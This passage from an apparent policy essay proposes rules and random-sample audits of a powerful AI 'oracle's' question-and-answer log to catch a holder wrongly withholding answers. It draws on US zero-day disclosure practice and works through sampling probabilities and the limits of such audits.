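But the 39 disclosed flaws could be nearly all of those the government knew about or a small fraction. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* explains that the number of flaws agencies submitted, and the number they excluded from review, go to Congress in a classified report. The policy allows exceptions for sensitive operations and agreements with partners, and the details of those exceptions are classified too. The National Security Agency keeps the records and is required by the policy to be neutral in that role, but it also uses such flaws for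 spying.

A rule for an oracle could correct some of these weaknesses. The holder would record a reason for each exception, publish the total number of exceptions and let an independent body decide whether to renew them. Some exceptions, such as instructions for a biological weapon, should last indefinitely. For a chip process, a year might be too long, because in the earlier model an answer can lose most of its value before a deadline that seems generous.

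### Auditing the log

A stronger check would be a complete log of every question and answer, from which outside auditors draw entries at random. Suppose that the holder has wrongly withheld 5% of the logged answers. Each draw then has a 95% chance of missing them, and the chance that 60 draws find at least one is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%.

If the log is large, the number of draws needed depends on how common violations are and hardly at all on the log's length. Sixty draws would be enough whether the log held ten thousand answers or ten million.

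| Share of logged answers wrongly withheld | Chance that 60 draws find one | Draws needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 2,995 |

The calculation assumes that the log is complete. If the holder leaves out four-fifths of the answers it has wrongly withheld, the chance of finding one in 60 draws falls from 95% to about 47%. If it leaves them all out, no number of draws will find one. The holder also mustn't be able to predict which entries the auditors will draw, or change them afterwards.

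Auditors could make it harder to leave questions out of the log by comparing it with the system's use of computing power. If the logged questions account for only 80% of the running time, the holder would have to explain the rest. The holder could also publish a digital fingerprint of each day's log, which would expose any later change without revealing the contents. Neither check would detect a secret copy of the system running on computers the auditors don't know about.

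The calculation also assumes that auditors can recognise a wrongly withheld answer. If they recognise only half of those they draw, 60 draws have a 78% chance of exposing at least one, and they need 119 draws to get back to 95%. Auditors may also object to answers that were handled properly. If they do so 5% of the time, they have a 95% chance of objecting at least once in 60 draws even when every answer was handled properly. So a single objection should lead to a closer look before any penalty, and everyone needs to agree beforehand on what counts as wrongful withholding.

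Random draws are least useful against the behaviour the sorting prediction describes. If a holder wrongly keeps one decisive answer out of 10,000, an audit of 60 randomly drawn answers has a 99.4% chance of missing it. If the holder has listed that answer among 100 declared exceptions, auditors can find it by reading all 100. They should therefore examine every declared exception and use random draws to look for withheld answers among the rest.

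Auditors who do this will see the system's most decisive and dangerous answers, so they could leak them. A holder will want few auditors, all strictly vetted, while recipients will want some from their own countries. Nuclear inspectors face a milder version of this problem, because they can measure how much uranium a plant has enriched without learning how to build its centrifuges. Auditors will find it much harder to judge whether a holder should have shared an answer if they can't read it.
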